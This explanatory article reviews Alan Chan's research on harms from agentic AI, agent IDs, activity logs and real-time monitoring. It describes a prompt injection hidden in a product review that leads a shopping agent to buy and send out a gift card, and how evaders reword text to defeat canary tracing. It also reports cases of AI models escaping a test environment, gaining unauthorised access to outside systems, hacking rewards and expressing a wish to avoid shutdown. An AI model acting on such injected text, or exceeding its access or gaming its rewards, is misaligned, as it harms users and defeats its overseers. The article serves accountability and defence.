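# Alan Chan on the harms of AI agents and visibility into what they do

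## Who Alan Chan is and what makes an AI system an agent

Alan Chan is a Senior Research Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, where he works mainly on AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues goals largely by acting in the world itself, for instance by browsing websites, sending emails or buying goods, with little human instruction on how to do so. Chan came to the subject from mathematics and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. He took a master's degree with Martha White at the University of Alberta, then did his doctorate at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. MATS's *Alan Chan*, a short biography, lists Nicolas Le Roux and David Krueger as his doctoral advisers. He was already at GovAI when he finished the doctorate in 2024.

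Late in his doctorate, Chan told Filan in *Alan Chan on Agent Infrastructure*, an interview for the podcast AXRP, that he had started working on governance one and a half to two years earlier. He has been less exact about why he changed fields, but the likeliest reasons are in the Future of Life Institute's *Alan Chan*, a profile from his Mila years. There he gave a chance of more than 30% that artificial general intelligence would arrive before 2035, and wrote that "no alignment solution looks on track for 2035". Alignment is the problem of getting a system to try to do what its overseers intend. He added that "alignment is not sufficient for safety", since people could still misuse an aligned system and powerful systems could still come into conflict. At the time he hoped to build tests of language models that would convince policymakers to coordinate. He still works on measurement. *Measuring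 AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposed metrics for how far AI has taken over AI research and whether human oversight is keeping up.

Nearly all of Chan's papers have several authors, and the ideas in them belong to the group unless he has stated them alone.

### Four characteristics of agency

The account of agency behind this work comes from *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023), a paper with 22 authors presented at a Chicago conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Chan and his colleagues disputed a view they found in that field, that the people who design an algorithm control its behaviour. They argued that this can be false for systems that learn, even when nobody has made a mistake, because the designers supply a goal and a learning method, and the system develops a way of reaching the goal that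 no one specified.

Chan and his co-authors named four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination, rather than drawing a line between agents and everything else. *Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can accomplish a goal set by its designers or operators without being told how. *Directness of impact* is the degree to which its actions affect the world without a human mediating or intervening. *Goal-directedness* is the degree to which it acts as if it were designed or trained to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. *Long-term planning* is the degree to which it makes decisions that depend on one another over time to reach a goal, or makes predictions over a long horizon.

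Each of these is a matter of degree, so agency is too. The paper's example is a literature review. With a search engine, a person types the queries, reads the papers, follows up the bibliographies and writes the text. A more agentic system needs only the topic and does the rest, so the person no longer chooses which papers count as relevant (and may not be able to). Agency differs from autonomy in the usual engineering sense, which means running for a long time without an operator. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, which are highly autonomous but affect only the product in front of them. They write that such robots have no agency, which seems slightly inconsistent with a concept that is supposed to have no cut-off.

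A purchase shows how the characteristics come apart. Suppose someone wants to pay less for a television. They could use a search engine, a chatbot that can only converse, or one of the personal assistants called dots that OpenAI offers inside ChatGPT. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company describes a dot that notices a price cut of $300 on a television its user bought weeks ago, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also sign in to websites, and a feature called Wallet completes purchases with the user's approval, as Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, reported. Chan and colleagues published no scores for such products, but their definitions suggest ratings along these lines:

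| | Search engine | Chatbot without tools | Shopping agent (a dot, December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | Low: the user picks the queries and the links | Medium: the user names a budget and the model decides what to compare | High: it can look for savings before the user asks |
| Directness of impact | Low: it displays pages | Low: the user has to act on the advice | Medium: it signs in to websites, but refunds and payments wait for approval |
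| Goal-directedness | Medium: it ranks pages by measures of relevance | Medium: it produces a reply that fits the request | High: it works towards a saving or a purchase |
| Long-term planning | Low: each query stands more or less alone | Low to medium: it keeps track within a conversation | High: it follows a price for weeks and acts on a change |

Goal-directedness is the hardest of the four characteristics to judge from outside, because it depends on what the developer trained the system to maximise. Directness of impact depends partly on the user. If a user approves every request without reading it, the system is in effect acting without human oversight, even though the software is the same.

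### The case for anticipating harm

In 2023, Chan and colleagues argued for worrying about such systems before they had done much damage, because developers were building more agentic systems and companies were putting them to use. Their research examples were Cicero, which combined a language model with planning to play the negotiation game Diplomacy at human level, and DreamerV3, which learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data. Commercially, Google was using reinforcement learning to control cooling systems, and YouTube, Meta and Spotify were using it to recommend content. AutoGPT, then new, chained calls to GPT-4 to carry out a high-level task on a user's computer.

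They expected the trend to continue, partly for economic reasons. An agent that needs less supervision costs less to run, and one that is free to choose its method can search a larger range of solutions, including some better than any a person would find. Their example is move 37 in AlphaGo's match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which looked confusing but helped win the game. The argument is weaker where mistakes are expensive, since an unsupervised error can cost more than the supervision would have. Armed forces have a different motive, because if one military gains speed by removing human decisions, its rivals may feel forced to follow, whatever they think of the risk. Prestige also plays a part. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", even though he believed governments would use AI to terrorise people.

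The draft EU AI Act at the time sorted systems by type of use and level of risk, and Britain planned to regulate sector by sector, so neither dealt with agentic systems that cut across many uses. Agency might also increase without anybody intending it, which Chan and colleagues call emergent agency. Language models learn to predict text, yet researchers found that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved their multi-step reasoning, which long tasks require. A rule that applies only to systems their makers describe as agents would miss emergent agency.

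### What could go wrong

Chan and colleagues begin their list of harms with systemic and delayed ones, which spread through society and appear long after their cause. Decisions that look trivial individually may together do lasting damage. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to rising rents across the United States. They also worry about recommendation systems that optimise engagement over long periods, because such systems have an incentive to change what users want as well as to serve it. They concede that the evidence on social media's effects on mental health and polarisation is mixed, but call for caution because the platforms are so large.

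Collective disempowerment, the next harm, is the loss of a community's capacity to decide together how to govern itself. Humans could lose power altogether. A state might hand tax policy to an algorithm outright, or many separate organisations might each delegate a little more every year, with none seeing a risk large enough to make it stop. Taking the power back could be hard, since it is difficult to specify the right objective for a system, and a system with the right objective in training may still behave quite differently in new surroundings. Citizens would also struggle to understand the system, because one decision reveals little about a plan that runs for years. The paper draws on the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that political authority loses legitimacy when people cannot know the reasons for its decisions.

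Alternatively, power could concentrate in what the sociologists Jenna Burrell and Marion Fourcade call the "coding elite", the software developers, technology executives, investors and professors who move easily between these roles. Large companies produce most large-scale machine-learning results, and if scale is the main route to agency, they will own the most agentic systems. Those systems would then extend their owners' influence to work that algorithms could not previously do, such as running a business. Reducing one of these risks can increase the other, because if developers keep tight control of their agents, humans lose less power overall but more of it stays with the developers.

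The remaining category is harms yet to be identified, although the mechanisms behind them are well known. In reward hacking, a system exploits its measure of success in a way its designers did not foresee. One system trained to score points in the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly to collect them and never finished the race. Nobody can list in advance how systems might do the same in finance, health care or law. Larger models can also begin to hack their rewards quite abruptly, because they are better at finding loopholes. A related concern is that systems may adopt instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any purpose, such as getting money or avoiding being switched off. The paper cites an experiment in which further reinforcement learning made a language model more likely to express such goals, with no apparent instruction to do so. Chan and his co-authors warn against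 reading too much into this, because expressing a desire is different from acting on it.

### Objections

One objection to calling an algorithm an agent is that a company could then blame the algorithm for harm. Chan and colleagues answer that agency and responsibility are separate matters. An employer can be liable for negligent hiring when an employee causes harm, and this doesn't mean the employee lacks agency. They also argue that people who rule out machine agency from the start will fail to notice when they are giving up their own. Their answer establishes that some human remains responsible, but not which one, and that question is harder when the developer, the company running the agent and the user are all different parties.

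A more technical objection is that progress may be slow. AI researchers have been overoptimistic before, benchmarks can mislead, and the language models of 2023 planned badly. Chan and colleagues accepted all of this but replied that scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's performance and the computing power and data used to train it, suggested that agency would grow even without a breakthrough. Companies might also refuse to deploy systems that fail, but they thought this barrier, though real, was "unfortunately weak" against hype and heavy investment.

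Another objection is that forecasting more agentic systems is techno-determinist, because it makes them seem inevitable and so relieves their makers of the duty to stop. Chan and his co-authors reply that a person can campaign to ban a use of AI while also working to reduce the damage in case the campaign fails. They admit that such work can itself add to the sense of inevitability, and they rely on careful framing to avoid this, which is probably their weakest answer.

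### Grading agency, or forbidding the top grade

The 2023 paper's suggested remedies include metrics for agency and a threshold of agency above which a system could not be used in sectors such as energy, finance or criminal justice. Others have since developed both ideas further.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters, so modest power over physical objects can rank as high as greater power exercised through human intermediaries. ChatGPT-3.5 scores 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. In the same order, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores 3, 3, 4 and 3, and a Waymo driverless car scores 4, 4, 4 and 2.

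Much of this overlaps with the earlier scheme, since autonomy partly matches underspecification and goal complexity partly matches long-term planning. Chan and colleagues' directness of impact is as high for a program that plays a video game unaided as for one that moves money, but efficacy separates the two by their stakes. Generality has no counterpart in the 2023 list, which treats breadth as making a system more useful but not more agentic. The later scheme is probably easier for regulators to use because it ties each dimension to a form of oversight, such as continuous monitoring for highly autonomous systems. Its numbers are still judgements, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the efficacy grades as heuristics that need refinement. They also stress that a profile describes a particular deployment and changes when someone gives the same model new tools.

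Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) take a firmer line in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They describe five levels of autonomy, from a model whose output has no effect on what a program does next to one that creates and executes new code. They considered values such as privacy, safety and accuracy, and found that risks to people grow as users cede control and that full autonomy brings no clear benefit to offset those risks. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and only human cross-checking exposed the error. They also respond to people who want general intelligence to help with the climate or economic growth, arguing that humans should keep some control over that too.

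It is unclear where the prohibition begins. In their text, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs code "beyond predefined constraints", but in their table of levels, it only has to write and run new code. By the table's definition, ordinary programming assistants are already at the prohibited level. By the text's stricter definition, whether a system is prohibited depends on its constraints, so anyone enforcing the prohibition has to find out what those constraints are and whether they hold.

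### The forecast against late 2026

In 2023 Chan and colleagues expected systems "appreciably more agentic" than those of the day, but they explicitly did not claim that anything far beyond the prototypes then in development would come soon. One of those prototypes, Adept's ACT-1, was supposed to find and buy an item online from a single text command. Products of that sort now have millions of users. On 8 September 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that, according to the company's *Introducing Muse* (2026), "proactively helps people meet their goals". CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half.

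The number of accounts overstates how many people use an agent. Internal data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, from some weeks after the launch, show more than 3 million people giving Muse at least one prompt a week and more than 4 million using it in some way. So perhaps a million people used the agent in a given week without telling it to do anything, a kind of underspecification the 2023 paper hardly considered. OpenAI's dots were at first open only to Pro subscribers and reached the cheaper Plus plan worldwide on 2 December. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, treats this expansion as part of a contest with Meta.

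The economic incentive and the worry about people whom nobody consulted have both turned out much as predicted. *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* (Bell, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse to earn more per user than Meta's apps do. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) points out that the agent's memory of friends, family and contacts could draw on 3.9 billion Meta users, most of whom have never opened it. The record on directness of impact is more mixed. Early in 2025, Mitchell and colleagues noted that technology companies were holding back from agents that buy things autonomously, because an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. By December 2026, OpenAI's agents could shop, but a person still had to approve the payment.

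### Visibility and agent infrastructure

User counts give very little information about what the agents do once people have switched them on. Chan and his co-authors call this missing information *visibility*. The abstract of their paper *Visibility into AI Agents*, on Mila's *Alan Chan* page, defines it as information about where, why, how and by whom certain AI agents are used. They consider it critical for judging whether existing rules work and for holding people to account.

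Several parties hold pieces of this information. A *developer* builds an AI system or a component of it. A *deployer* runs the system and serves it to users, and a *service provider* runs a website or tool that the agent visits. With dots, OpenAI is both developer and deployer, and the shop that receives the refund request is a service provider. The shop deals with an *instance*, one running copy of the system for one user, with its own history, roughly equivalent to a single chat session. Two instances of the same model may have quite different instructions and permissions, so the shop can learn little about the agent from the model's name.

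*Agent infrastructure* means the technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with and affect the world. In his interview with Filan, Chan compares it to the internet, where common protocols and public-key cryptography let strangers deal with one another securely. One proposed piece is an agent ID, which would let the shop identify whose agent it is dealing with. An activity log, which records what the agent did, helps with visibility after the event.

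Chan calls making agents themselves safer useful and probably necessary, but he also wants infrastructure in place in case that fails. Competition may lead companies to skip safety measures, or good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations. He was also unsure how fast AI would improve, and looked for measures that people with very different expectations could accept. His analogy is road safety. Societies train drivers carefully, but even careful drivers make mistakes, so some societies also build roundabouts, which are safer than ordinary intersections.

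## Identifying an agent and who answers for it

A shop that receives an agent's refund request usually cannot tell who will answer for it if the request is fraudulent. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that somebody should be able to find out. Developers test their systems before release, but those tests don't cover changes that users and deployers may make later, such as training the system further, connecting it to new tools, or wrapping it in software that keeps it working towards a goal. An agent can also start other agents, and at the time nobody had a method for detecting this.

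Pre-release tests are also unlikely to reveal the delayed harms that the 2023 paper warned of. Chan and colleagues imagine a company that tells an agent to keep hiring the people who will contribute most over the long term. The agent screens CVs, interviews candidates, decides whom to hire and then judges how its hires perform. A bias in its choices could persist for years, and the worst effects might show up only across many companies using similar agents.

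People who delegate to other people already collect this sort of information. Employers supervise and review staff, shareholders rely on audits and company reports, and citizens can request government records. Chan and colleagues accept that these arrangements cost money and can invade privacy, but consider them necessary. The analogy is weaker for incentives, because an agent, unlike an employee who expects an audit, has no salary or reputation to protect in the ordinary sense. Information about agents is therefore most useful when it leads to a person or company that can change what the agents do.

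### Agent identifiers and agent cards

The most basic measure in the visibility paper is an agent identifier, a mark on an agent's outputs showing that an agent is involved and sometimes which one. Its designer has three choices to make, starting with which outputs carry it. An image could carry a watermark, and a request to a website could carry an extra line in its header. Identifiers might be required for purchases but not for weather queries, or only above a threshold, such as a certain amount of computing power.

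The designer also chooses who can see the identifier. For a payment, that could be the bank, the other party, or the company that runs the bank's software interface. An identifier can also be more or less specific. One that shows only that some agent took part is enough for measuring how much agents are used in finance, but an investigator needs one that points to a particular instance.

Further information can go on an *agent card*. The card may describe the underlying system, including its test results and past incidents. It may list the instance's goals, tools and permissions, and record whether a person or another agent started it. It may also name the user, the developers and the company supplying the computers. A regulator that hears an agent is running financial scams could match the identifier in the transaction records to a card, then ask the deployer to investigate or shut the agent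 down. A fuller card is more useful but more intrusive, so Chan and colleagues suggest including more detail for riskier activities.

### What an agent ID contains

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) describe a more detailed version in *IDs for AI Systems*. Their identifier has the form `system_identifier:instance_identifier`. The first part is the same for every instance of a system and changes when the underlying model changes, while the second is unique to each instance. They compare this to an aircraft's tail number, which identifies a particular Boeing 747 and can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history.

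The deployer would issue a new identifier whenever a user opens a new chat. A reopened chat would keep its old identifier, because its earlier context and incidents still matter. If the user regenerates an answer and then continues from both versions, each branch would get its own identifier and a link to their common ancestor. A system that a user has fine-tuned would get a new system identifier and a link to the original.

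Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest attaching documentation of the system (a "system card"), a database of incidents involving the system, and the IDs of parent and child instances to the identifier. The parent and child IDs are probably the most useful addition for investigators, but a user can easily break the link between instances by copying the text of an old chat into a new one by hand. The deployer would then have to compare that user's inputs across instances to find the connection, which is much more invasive.

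An ID is also useless if anyone can forge it. The paper considers three attacks:

- **Tampering:** an attacker alters the ID on its way to the recipient. TLS, the encryption that already protects most web traffic, guards against this.
- **ID spoofing:** an attacker writes a new ID and passes it off as the deployer's. The deployer can prevent this by signing IDs with a secret key. Recipients check the signature with a matching public key, and a trusted third party can confirm whose key it is.
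- **Instance spoofing:** an attacker presents somebody else's genuine ID with their own agent. A signature on the ID alone does not help here, because the ID is real. Chan and colleagues point to C2PA, a standard that cryptographically ties claims about origin to a particular piece of content, and suggest tying IDs to an instance's outputs in the same way.

These checks show who issued an ID and which instance it belongs to, but they cannot show that the information in it is correct. By April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, so even a perfectly secure ID could have pointed users to outdated documentation.

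Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) write in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that existing tools such as login tokens and IP addresses can help trace an incident, but neither reliably follows an agent across services.

| Existing method | What it can show | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| API token, a key that lets software use a service | Which user or device is calling that service | It does not follow the agent to other services or connect it to its sub-agents |
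| User account | Whose agents are active | It does not separate one user's agents from each other |
| IP address | Which network connection a request came from | Addresses change, and several people may share one |
| Watermark | That AI produced a piece of content | It does not identify the instance or the account behind it |

### Tracing a scam call

In the paper's clearest example, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam. The agent starts several sub-agents, possibly with different deployers, and each sub-agent calls victims through a telephone service. Each sub-agent gives the service an ID that names its deployer and links to the first agent's ID. The service stores the ID with its record of the call.

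When victims complain, the telephone company informs the police, who look up the call records and contact the deployers. The police may need a warrant to see the deployers' logs. They then follow the links between child and parent IDs from the sub-agents to the original agent, and from there to the user.

The scammer could avoid this by choosing deployers that do not issue IDs, or by running the agents without a deployer. The telephone company could refuse service to agents without IDs, but it would first have to recognise that an agent is calling. The scammer could also start each sub-agent by hand, so that no deployer records a link between them. Chan and colleagues note that police might trace the same calls through IP addresses and internet providers. On a conservative view, then, even IDs that work as intended only save time in an investigation that was already possible.

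### Binding an identity and certifying an agent

An agent ID need not name a person. Connecting an agent to someone who can be sued or prosecuted is a separate step, which Chan and colleagues call *identity binding*. It means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. Number plates do something similar for cars. A trusted intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only when there is good reason, much as internet providers can give subscriber details to criminal investigators.

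Binding can also stop one person from posing as many. The paper cites a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and creating fake accounts to stream it. An agent can also be bound to more than one party, such as the employee who uses it and the manager who reviews its work. This helps answer which human is responsible, a question the 2023 paper on harms left open, but a court would still have to divide the blame.

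*Certification* covers an agent's characteristics, which might include the tools it can use, how much autonomy it has, or whether it deletes sensitive information after a task. If other parties prefer certified agents, developers have a reason to build agents that qualify. But some claims are hard to check. To certify that nobody has hijacked an agent through prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, an auditor might have to inspect the agent's whole interaction history, including anything its user told it in private.

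Website privacy seals show how certification can fail. TRUSTe, later renamed TrustArc, sold seals to websites and claimed to verify their privacy policies, but often did not check them. Chan and colleagues cite Edelman's 2009 evidence that sites with the seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. This is adverse selection, because site owners with something to hide have more reason to buy a cheap sign of trust. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing certifiers and making them disclose their methods. That seems right, although someone has to pay for the oversight, and certifiers paid by the companies they certify will still be tempted to pass them.

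### Who could demand an ID

Scammers don't want to present an ID and honest users may not see the point of one, so most of the pressure to use IDs would have to come from the parties that agents deal with. Governments could require banks to ask for IDs when agents move large sums. Websites could offer a convenient software interface only to agents that identify themselves. Large companies could avoid agents without IDs, and personal assistants could warn their users about them, as browsers warn about insecure websites.

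A convenient interface was a stronger incentive for users in 2024 than it is now. Chan and colleagues observed that agents struggled with ordinary web pages and worked more reliably through dedicated software, which gave users a reason to accept the software's conditions. The 2025 paper warned that this advantage might not last. OpenAI's dots now sign in to websites on their own, so a shop that wants IDs probably has to restrict the service itself.

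Chan and his coauthors recommend only limited experiments with agent IDs. They single out large financial transactions and services through which agents contact people, because mistakes or fraud there have direct effects. A service might limit how many requests an agent without an ID can make, but should still let it in. They are cautious partly because nobody yet knows what information should justify turning an agent away.

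### Privacy, theft and the open web

An agent's ID can expose the person using the agent. Timestamps in an incident report may be enough to work out who that person is, and a government could force a deployer to reveal which account an ID belongs to. Chan and colleagues propose showing different parties different parts of an ID so that, for instance, only the authorities could see a user's name. This would limit what a shop learns, but it would give little protection against a government that can compel the deployer.

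The risk of profiling is harder to address. Services could track an ID from site to site, as advertisers do with cookies, and a long-running assistant would reveal a lot about its user's preferences. Companies might rank users by their agents' histories and deny service to people whose behaviour merely resembles that of fraudsters. Advertisers and political campaigns might also try to influence users through their agents. The paper describes these dangers well but mostly leaves them to further study.

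IDs could also make some crimes easier. With a stolen ID, an attacker's agent could send spam in an innocent person's name, and that person may lack the expertise to show that the ID system failed. Chan and colleagues say that everyone who can see an ID should learn when it has been compromised, and that investigators should not rely on an ID as their only evidence. They add that attackers could use leaked records to find out which agents handle valuable transactions and which websites those agents visit, and then plant prompt injections on those sites.

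IDs could also make the web less open. If most services insist on them, people who run their own agents could lose access or have to go through a large deployer. Users who dislike the system might have to join it anyway, because agents with IDs would increasingly deal only with each other. The suggested remedy is a free, automated issuer modelled on Let's Encrypt, the non-profit that made it easy for websites to obtain security certificates. This would lower the cost of getting an ID, but an ID that anyone can get is no evidence that an agent is trustworthy. Services that want such evidence will ask for more, which restores the barrier to access. The rule that agents without IDs keep some access is a better safeguard, although it depends on restraint from services that may gain by excluding them.

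### Delegation and payments

By 2025 some of these ideas were turning into protocols. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), which Chan lists among his work, sets out three things an outside party should be able to verify: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that the user has permitted the action. The user creates a digital authorisation, and the website or other agent checks it. People already let calendar applications read their appointments in a similar way, but an agent can do far more with the access.

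Several schemes cover payments made by agents. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which a signed mandate records what the user has authorised and is tied to the contents of the transaction. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, while OpenAI and Stripe have a standard for how agents check out. *Provable Authority* also proposes its own protocol for organisations, which checks an agent against the same record of authority that governs human staff, including limits on single and total amounts, before issuing a single-use credential.

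Chan and his co-authors thought money was one of the areas where IDs were most justified, so the industry has started in a sensible place. But these schemes mainly address whether an agent may make a particular purchase, which is a narrower question than what incidents it has been involved in or which agents it has started.

### Labels under Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable form. In the policy brief *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, Chan (2025) argued that this duty probably extends to what agents do online. He worried that people would mistake an agent's likes and shares on social media for human opinion.

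His legal argument starts from the Act's definition of an AI system, whose outputs include "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments", such as a purchase. The definition's list of outputs is also open, because it begins with "such as", and many actions by agents take the form of text anyway. In practice, a provider could add a line such as "AI_generated: True" to a web request and sign it, so that the recipient can check who wrote it. The brief cites Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard for signing agents' web requests, as an early version of this. Chan concedes that a user who can edit the request can delete the line.

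The European Commission took the opposite position in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which give web requests and browser actions as examples of things that need no mark because people are not meant to perceive them directly. The guidelines also exempt messages between agents that no human sees. They cover a comment that an agent writes on social media, but seemingly not the click that adds a like, which was Chan's leading example.

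Chan had written that Article 50 does not require information about whose AI system is acting. The European Commission's guidelines, however, read the article's separate duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI as covering this. Agents that interact with people must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. A dot would have to disclose both facts when it emails a shop assistant, but neither when it fills in an automated refund form. The guidelines also suggest that EU digital identity wallets could hold verifiable credentials for agents.

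Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026, web page updated in November). Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December to meet the marking duty, according to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* The guidelines are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice could still prefer Chan's reading.

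### Tracing an agent that carries no ID

A harmful agent may carry no ID. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2026 intrusion in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its own test. Nobody knew these were the same event until the two investigations were linked, because nothing in the attack traffic pointed to OpenAI.

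In their method, an authorised body, such as the police, plants a distinctive signal (a "canary") in something the agent will read and notes the time. It then asks the companies that host AI models to search their logs for that signal within a narrow time window. A match leads to the account behind the agent without needing the owner's cooperation.

If the owner is not trying to hide, an unusual reference code is enough. But a criminal could destroy the code by rewriting every incoming message before the model sees it. To handle this, the researchers use features of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the layout of a web page. The investigator secretly picks *k* features from a list of *n*, and the company looks for sessions that show at least *m* of them. In the tests on conversations, *n* was 30, *k* was 5 and *m* was 3. An evader therefore had to remove at least three of the five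 secret features. Without knowing which five they were, the evader had to remove 28 of the 30 to be certain of success.

With five planted features, the researchers measured the following rates:

| Setting | Found, no evasion | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
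| Hacking sessions | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the evader knows the whole list and changes every feature it finds. This works best in conversations, which is unfortunately the form that telephone and romance scams take. But in a test with nine planted features, rewriting more than doubled the length of the messages and lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in them. The figures for web pages and hacking may somewhat overstate the detector's performance, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave it more text to examine.

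Even a 1.5% error rate produces about 150 false matches if 10,000 conversations are active during the search window. A stricter setting, which requires at least six of nine features to match, cuts that to about 20 but finds only 79% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a ranked list for people to review, and want every request logged and open to audit.

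The method complements agent IDs more than it replaces them. It spares ordinary users from constantly identifying themselves, which avoids much of the privacy problem, but it doesn't help a shop decide whether to deal with an agent. It also works only if a company hosts the model and keeps logs, so it cannot trace agents whose owners run the model on their own machines.

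## Monitoring agents, keeping records and undoing harm

An agent ID can lead investigators to whoever runs an agent, but it doesn't stop or explain a bad purchase. Chan and his co-authors propose other measures for that, which are easier to compare with an invented example. Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy a kettle for under $60, and has already allowed it to spend up to $500 without asking. A review on the shop's website contains a prompt injection, hidden text that tells shopping agents to buy a $400 gift card and email the code to a stranger. The agent reads the review, buys the kettle and the gift card, and emails the code to the stranger.

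### Stopping the purchase as it happens

In real-time monitoring, the deployer or a service provider checks an agent's actions as they occur and flags or blocks the bad ones. In the visibility paper, Chan and colleagues expect software to do most of this, because agents are too fast and too numerous for people to follow. The monitor does not need stored logs. They compare it to a messaging app's filter, which can delete a harmful message at once without anybody keeping the conversation. This matters to businesses that don't want a deployer to hold their secrets. Some cloud companies already offered such customers language models without logging, provided the companies could still monitor for abuse, though Google's version kept logs for 72 hours.

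A monitor has to decide immediately, so it works best with clear rules, such as spending caps, limits on tools and bans on sending out sensitive data. In the kettle case, the $500 cap would miss the gift card. A ban on gift cards would catch it, as would checking each purchase against the user's request. The shop could apply the ban but not the check, because it never sees the request.

Some bad behaviour is visible only across many agents. If a thousand agents buy the same gift card within an hour, for example, they have probably been hit by the same attack. Chan and colleagues note that correlated price movements may indicate collusion between agents. They would also flag an agent that gains unusual influence, for instance by running many sub-agents, because its failure would do more damage. These comparisons require the monitor to keep some record of earlier actions, even if only running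 totals, so the privacy advantage is clearest when it checks one action at a time.

The infrastructure paper by Chan and colleagues describes an *oversight layer*, which consists of a monitoring system that detects when an agent needs intervention and an interface through which the user, a manager or a trusted automated system can intervene. Here, the layer would hold the gift card order and ask the user to approve it. The user could refuse and still get the kettle. If the user approves the order, the record of approval helps settle who is responsible. The interface also lets a person help a stuck agent without restarting the whole task.

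People may ignore warnings that are frequent or complicated, and they tend to trust automated systems without checking them enough. An automated overseer avoids some of these problems, but a capable one costs more to run and a cheaper one may miss more. Companies may also have commercial reasons not to give users more control. Chan and colleagues point out that the big social media companies have not let users turn down sensational content, a change that could reduce advertising revenue. A company that earns money from its agents' purchases has a similar reason not to make them easy to block.

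### Activity logs

Finding out why the gift card is gone requires an activity log, which stores selected inputs and outputs of an agent. Both deployers and service providers can keep one. The deployer's log could show the user's request, the review as the agent read it, and the decision to buy. The shop's log could show the order and the account that posted the review, which the deployer has no way of knowing.

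A deployer could record everything, or only summaries or samples. Detailed logs cost more to store and analyse, and they reveal more about users, so Chan and colleagues would match the detail to the risk. But a log with too little detail can be useless. An investigator who reads the entry "bought a kettle and a gift card" would find no trace of the hidden text.

How long to keep logs depends on how soon somebody would notice the harm. The $400 charge would appear on the next bank statement. But if the hidden text had instead nudged agents towards one brand of kettle, no buyer would have complained, and the pattern might have emerged only after months and thousands of purchases. Chan and colleagues therefore argue that logs may have to outlast the agent by a long time. If a user starts a new agent with the old one's memory, investigators may also have to combine the two agents' logs.

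Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has found serious incidents by searching old records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 stored transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. That search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after a month, it probably would not have found the January incident. But these transcripts came largely from the company's own tests and training, and keeping customers' logs for that long would be much more intrusive.

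### Limiting who sees the logs

The log of an agent that shops, reads email and books travel can reveal much of its user's private life. Agents may also be easier to monitor than people, because so much of what agents do passes through a deployer. Chan and colleagues worry that governments or deployers could abuse this visibility. Among other measures, they propose limiting the amount and detail of the information that can be accessed.

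Granularity is how detailed the information is. Information can be aggregated into statistics, de-identified (separate records without names) or identifiable. Quantity is how many records a party can access: all of them, those that match an approved search, or particular records that the party has given a compelling reason to see.

A consumer regulator that wants to know how often attackers trick shopping agents needs only aggregated figures. A researcher could study how the attacks work from de-identified logs of gift card purchases. A bank handling a user's complaint needs one identifiable record, and an independent adjudicator could approve the bank's request for it. Some regulators need identifying information about many people or firms. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, for example, collects it on large traders so that it can add up their activity across accounts and brokers.

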